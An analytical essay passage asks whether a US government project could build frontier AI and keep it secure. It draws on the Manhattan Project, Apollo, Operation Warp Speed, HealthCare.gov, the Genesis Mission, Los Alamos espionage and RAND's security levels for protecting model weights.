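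On 8 December 2025, federal prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network accused of smuggling or trying to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to China and elsewhere. The same day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25 percent. The H200 scores more than six times as high as the H20, which his administration had blocked in April. In January 2026, BIS issued rules for considering these sales case by case. More inspectors could have caught more smugglers, but they couldn't have stopped the H200 sales that the president had decided to allow.

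## Whether governments run large technical projects well and keep them secret

Aschenbrenner wants the US government to build frontier AI and guard it from foreign spies, a much larger job than deciding who may buy a chip. People who think the government could succeed usually cite the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. But those projects are famous because they worked, so a fair test also has to include a failure and the ordinary record of large projects.

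### The Manhattan Project

The American bomb effort started slowly. A government committee on uranium first met in October 1939, and $6,000 for Enrico Fermi's experiments followed in February 1940. According to the Department of Energy's history of the project, scientists did most of the early work in university laboratories, mainly with money from private foundations. In 1941, two expert reviews gave no assurance that a weapon would be ready in time for the war. In July of that year, American officials became more confident when they saw a British report estimating that a bomb would need only about ten kilograms of uranium-235 and could be ready in roughly two years.

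The project still had problems at first after it got more money. In summer 1942, the first army officer in charge, Colonel James Marshall, put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once. In September, the army gave overall command to Leslie Groves, who had built the Pentagon. Within two days, Groves acted to get the site. Nobody knew which method of producing the bomb material would work, so the project pursued four. In November, it dropped one and moved to full-scale plants for the other three without first trying them at a smaller scale.

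That December, Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, told President Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, so he was almost exactly right. But Germany, the rival that American scientists had feared most, had surrendered in May.

Secrecy let Groves ignore ordinary politics as long as the White House backed him. A secret AI project would have the same advantage, but its leaders would also escape the scrutiny that might stop them from abusing their power.

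### Apollo, Warp Speed and HealthCare.gov

President Kennedy set Apollo's goal in May 1961, and two astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, five months before his deadline. NASA received more than 4 percent of federal spending at its peak in 1966. James Webb ran the agency for most of those eight years, and private contractors built most of the equipment.

Apollo also offers some evidence about whether a government would interrupt a race for the sake of safety. After a fire killed three astronauts during a test in January 1967, NASA redesigned the capsule and didn't fly another crew for 21 months, even though it was racing the Soviet Union. However, it stopped only after people had died, and an AI project might not get a second chance.

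Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines, started in May 2020 and backed six candidates. Regulators authorized two of them that December, a third in February 2021 and a fourth in July 2022, but never authorized the other two. Suppose that each vaccine had a 30 percent chance of being ready within a year and that these chances were independent. The chance of getting at least one would be:

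1 − 0.7⁶ = 0.88, or 88 percent

Backing several AI projects would raise the chance of success, as it does with vaccines, but a failed AI project could do much more harm than the money wasted on a failed vaccine.

HealthCare.gov, the website where Americans could buy insurance under President Obama's health reforms, crashed within two hours of its launch on 1 October 2013. Only six people managed to choose a plan that day, according to GovCIO Media's *Lessons Learned Over a Decade with Health Care Marketplace*. The agency responsible had spent nearly $800 million and relied heavily on contractors to plan and build the site. Federal Times (2015) reported that the agency hadn't made sure the contracts met the necessary requirements, and ThinkAdvisor (2016) reported that nobody below the head of the agency was in charge of the project. Staff also resisted hearing bad news, according to The Daily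 Signal's account of the official inquiry.

The government then brought in a small group of engineers, several from technology companies, who worked with the existing contractors and got the site running in about two months. By the end of the first enrolment period, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan, according to the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, 2017). The Atlantic reported in 2015 that a small team later replaced the login system, which had cost about $250 million, with one that cost about $4 million. The quick repair suggests that a government's competence can improve a lot in a few months with the right people in charge. But the engineers could fix the website after its launch, and that might be impossible with a dangerous AI.

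| Project | Early estimate | Actual cost | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $500 million | $1.9 billion by the end of 1945 | 34 months from Groves's appointment to the first test | Worked, but after Germany's surrender |
| Apollo | $20 billion | $25.4 billion | 8 years | Met its deadline |
| Operation Warp Speed | About $10 billion | About $18 billion by late 2020 | 7 months to the first authorized vaccine | Very effective vaccines, but far fewer early doses than planned |
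| HealthCare.gov (main system) | $56 million | $209 million by February 2014 | 2 years to launch, 2 months to repair | Failed, then worked |

The Manhattan Project cost almost four times what Roosevelt approved in December 1942, based on the total in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The main part of HealthCare.gov went over budget by nearly the same factor, so overspending doesn't distinguish the successful project from the failed one. More than 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's money went to the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and only 4 percent to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapons. A state AI project would probably also spend much more on data centres than on researchers.

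### How large projects usually turn out

The Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on more than 16,000 large projects, both public and private. In *How Big Things Get Done*, a 2023 book with Dan Gardner, he reports that only 8.5 percent finished on time and within budget, and only 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits. Computing projects cost 73 percent more than planned on average. About 18 percent of them went more than 50 percent over budget, and those projects overran by 447 percent on average.

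The US Government Accountability Office, a federal auditor, reported in 2025 that the largest American weapons programmes would take almost 12 years on average to deliver their first usable equipment. If AGI is only a few years away, as some people expect, a state project would have to move several times faster.

Companies don't necessarily run large technical projects better than governments do. In 2011, Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier studied 1,471 computing projects, most of them in public agencies, and found that one in six went over budget by an average of 200 percent. The private projects in their sample did about as badly as the public ones.

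Private companies have done much better with rockets. NASA estimated in 2011 that developing a rocket like SpaceX's Falcon 9 in its usual way would have cost about $4 billion, while SpaceX said it had spent about $300 million. But some companies do better than others. In 2014, NASA hired both SpaceX and Boeing to fly astronauts to the International Space Station, and agreed to pay Boeing more. SpaceX first carried a crew there in 2020. Boeing did so in 2024, and its two astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule. NASA got what it needed because it had hired both companies.

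The Manhattan Project was slightly late and far over budget, which makes it a bad project by Flyvbjerg's standards. His averages suggest that a state AI project would also be late and expensive, but not necessarily that it would fail. A government trying to beat China could tolerate the expense much more easily than the delay.

### What the successes had that AI may lack

Anyone could check whether Apollo had reached the Moon or a bomb had exploded. Officials in charge of an AI project could also measure whether its models were becoming more capable, but not yet whether they were safe. Managers under pressure tend to focus on what they can measure, so the project might succeed in making its models more capable, and therefore more dangerous, while neglecting safety.

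Emergency powers and money would be easier to get, at least after a serious incident. During Covid, officials used the Defense Production Act to give vaccine makers priority for supplies, and they could use it for chips. Keeping good leaders may be harder. Leslie Groves led the Manhattan Project until the bombs were finished, and James Webb led NASA until shortly before the Moon landing, but the Commerce Department's AI testing unit lost two directors in 2026.

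The biggest difference between the Manhattan Project and a government AI project is who has the expertise. In 1942, most leading nuclear physicists worked at universities, and many were eager to help defeat Germany. AI companies now employ most of the leading researchers, own or rent the computers, and know how to train frontier models. They also pay far more than a government normally can. A government could try to hire their staff, but a good AI team depends on many small decisions about data, debugging and whom to promote, and the team may not work as well in a new organization.

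The government could hire whole companies instead, as Groves hired the chemical firm DuPont to produce plutonium. DuPont was reluctant to take the job and warned him that mass production by 1945 was unlikely. It had no plutonium business to protect, so its advice was fairly disinterested. An AI company would have much more reason to exaggerate its progress or play down a risk. Officials would have to write good contracts and recognize bad work, which they failed to do with HealthCare.gov.

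The government would also have to preserve some competition. The Manhattan Project tried several methods at once and Operation Warp Speed backed several companies, but merging the AI companies could leave the government with only one team and one approach. The government could keep rival teams inside a single project, though they would still depend on the same leaders.

### The Genesis Mission

The US government already has an AI project, the Genesis Mission, that officials have compared to the Manhattan Project. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade, which is a very different goal from building AGI.

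The project has moved fairly quickly. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) lists 297 research projects across 369 institutions and a new supercomputer, Lux, that came online in less than a year. A $293 million call for proposals attracted more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks.

The project's shared computing platform progressed less smoothly. After several delays, officials presented it in July with a pre-recorded video, and some of the audience were disappointed, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). The platform could save scientists a lot of time by letting them choose a frontier model and start work without waiting for a purchasing office. But even setting up a single login for all the partners took months of technical and administrative work.

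Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, says a lack of money is limiting it. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that both houses of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow at most about $468 million for Genesis work. That is roughly 0.007 percent of federal spending, compared with NASA's 4 percent in 1966. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil has also had to deny reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

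Companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, or about five times the Senate figure. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, names Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors. Genesis has therefore given some evidence that the government can organize thousands of scientists to use private AI, but little evidence about whether the government could build frontier AI itself, because companies supply the project's frontier models.

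### Spies at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union. In September 1941, almost a year before the army set up the project, Soviet intelligence first heard that Britain and the United States were discussing a bomb, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*. At Los Alamos, the British physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on detailed information about the bomb's design. Another physicist, Theodore Hall, separately supplied information that helped confirm Fuchs's reports, and an army machinist, David Greenglass, also spied there. Gibson (2025), in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, adds a fourth spy, the army technician Oscar Seborer, whose role became public only in 2019.

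Security officers did catch some people. They put suspected scientists under surveillance and had some of them drafted into the military to get them away from secret work. But most of the spies they missed had volunteered out of political conviction, so looking for bribes wouldn't have exposed them.

In April 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov warned Stalin about a possible bomb after noticing that British and American scientists had almost stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Foreign intelligence agencies would probably also notice if many leading AI researchers suddenly went to work at a secure government site.

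OSTI estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The device the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 had virtually the same design as the first American one. A leak that saved a rival that much time could be even more serious in AI, where a country's whole lead might be less than a year.

American agencies have continued to lose secrets. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, copied an enormous number of its files. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published some of the NSA's hacking tools, and attackers used one of them in WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. WikiLeaks published the CIA's hacking tools in 2017. An internal CIA review found that the agency hadn't noticed the theft for about a year, and might never have noticed if the thief had given the files to a foreign government instead of WikiLeaks.

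Hacking tools are a good comparison for model weights because both are powerful digital files that a thief can copy whole. Still, a list of known leaks makes governments look worse at secrecy than they are, because it leaves out the secrets they kept. The US Air Force flew its F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before admitting in 1988 that it existed.

### What protecting a model would take

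The most detailed study of how to protect model weights comes from the research organization RAND. For its report, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff from AI companies. It defined five security levels by the attacks that a system could probably stop:

- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops most professional hackers looking for an easy target.
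- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.
- Level 4 stops most standard operations by the world's most capable hacking organizations.
- Level 5 stops those organizations' highest-priority operations.

The weights are very large, which helps the defenders. A frontier model can take up terabytes, so a company can limit how quickly data leaves the building. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need more than three weeks to copy it:

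2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

RAND also recommends letting fewer people near the weights. Suppose that one employee in a thousand would spy for a foreign state. If 1,000 people have access, the chance that at least one of them is a spy is 63 percent. If only 50 do, it is about 5 percent:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.05

Ideas about how to train AI models are harder to protect than the models' weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that someone can give away a valuable training method in a short conversation or a few lines of code. Keeping such methods from the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel and remote work. Those measures would slow research, and many AI researchers would surely rather work elsewhere.

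### Could only a government do it?

Aschenbrenner is probably right that no company could reach Level 5 alone. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, thought the United States was still years from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo explained that companies spend too little on security because they would suffer only part of the harm from a theft, and because outspending their rivals may make them fall behind. Nevo expected full-scale Level 5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars, and thought even one was unlikely without government support. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put most companies at Level 2 or 3, and estimated that reaching Level 5 could take five years of research.

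But Nevo also wrote that no existing facility could both allow full use of frontier AI and protect it from the most capable states. The government therefore couldn't just move a company's models into a building it already had.

The technology has since become less of an obstacle, at least for running finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that a Level 5 centre for this purpose could be built today with proven technology. The centre would have limited outside connections, fixed software and strict limits on physical access. An army might accept those conditions, but they would be very awkward for a public chatbot, or for researchers who change their software daily while training a new model.

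Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought replied to Aschenbrenner that the government could secure several private projects instead of one. Nevo's plan is compatible with that approach. Under the plan, the government would own the most secure data centres and run them in partnership with companies, and it could share its security tools with the whole industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort by AI companies, chip suppliers and national security leaders to write a shared standard, which does not require a merger.

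Protecting several projects would probably cost more than protecting one, because each would need its own vetted staff and secure systems. But a single project might not be easier to defend. Hadshar and Davidson note that if it grew much larger than all the companies it replaced, it could have more people and buildings for spies to target.

Hadshar and Davidson have the better argument on this narrow question. A government has spies, security clearances and expert hackers that companies lack, but it can use them to help more than one company, as it already does with weapons manufacturers. That help has limits, as in the case of Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with hackers in China to steal military aircraft data from Boeing and other American contractors. A single government project might not stop a determined state either, given how much the Soviet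 Union learned from spies inside Los Alamos. Hadshar and Davidson suspect that centralizing AI would protect models more from weaker thieves than from China, which would have the resources and a stronger motive to keep trying.
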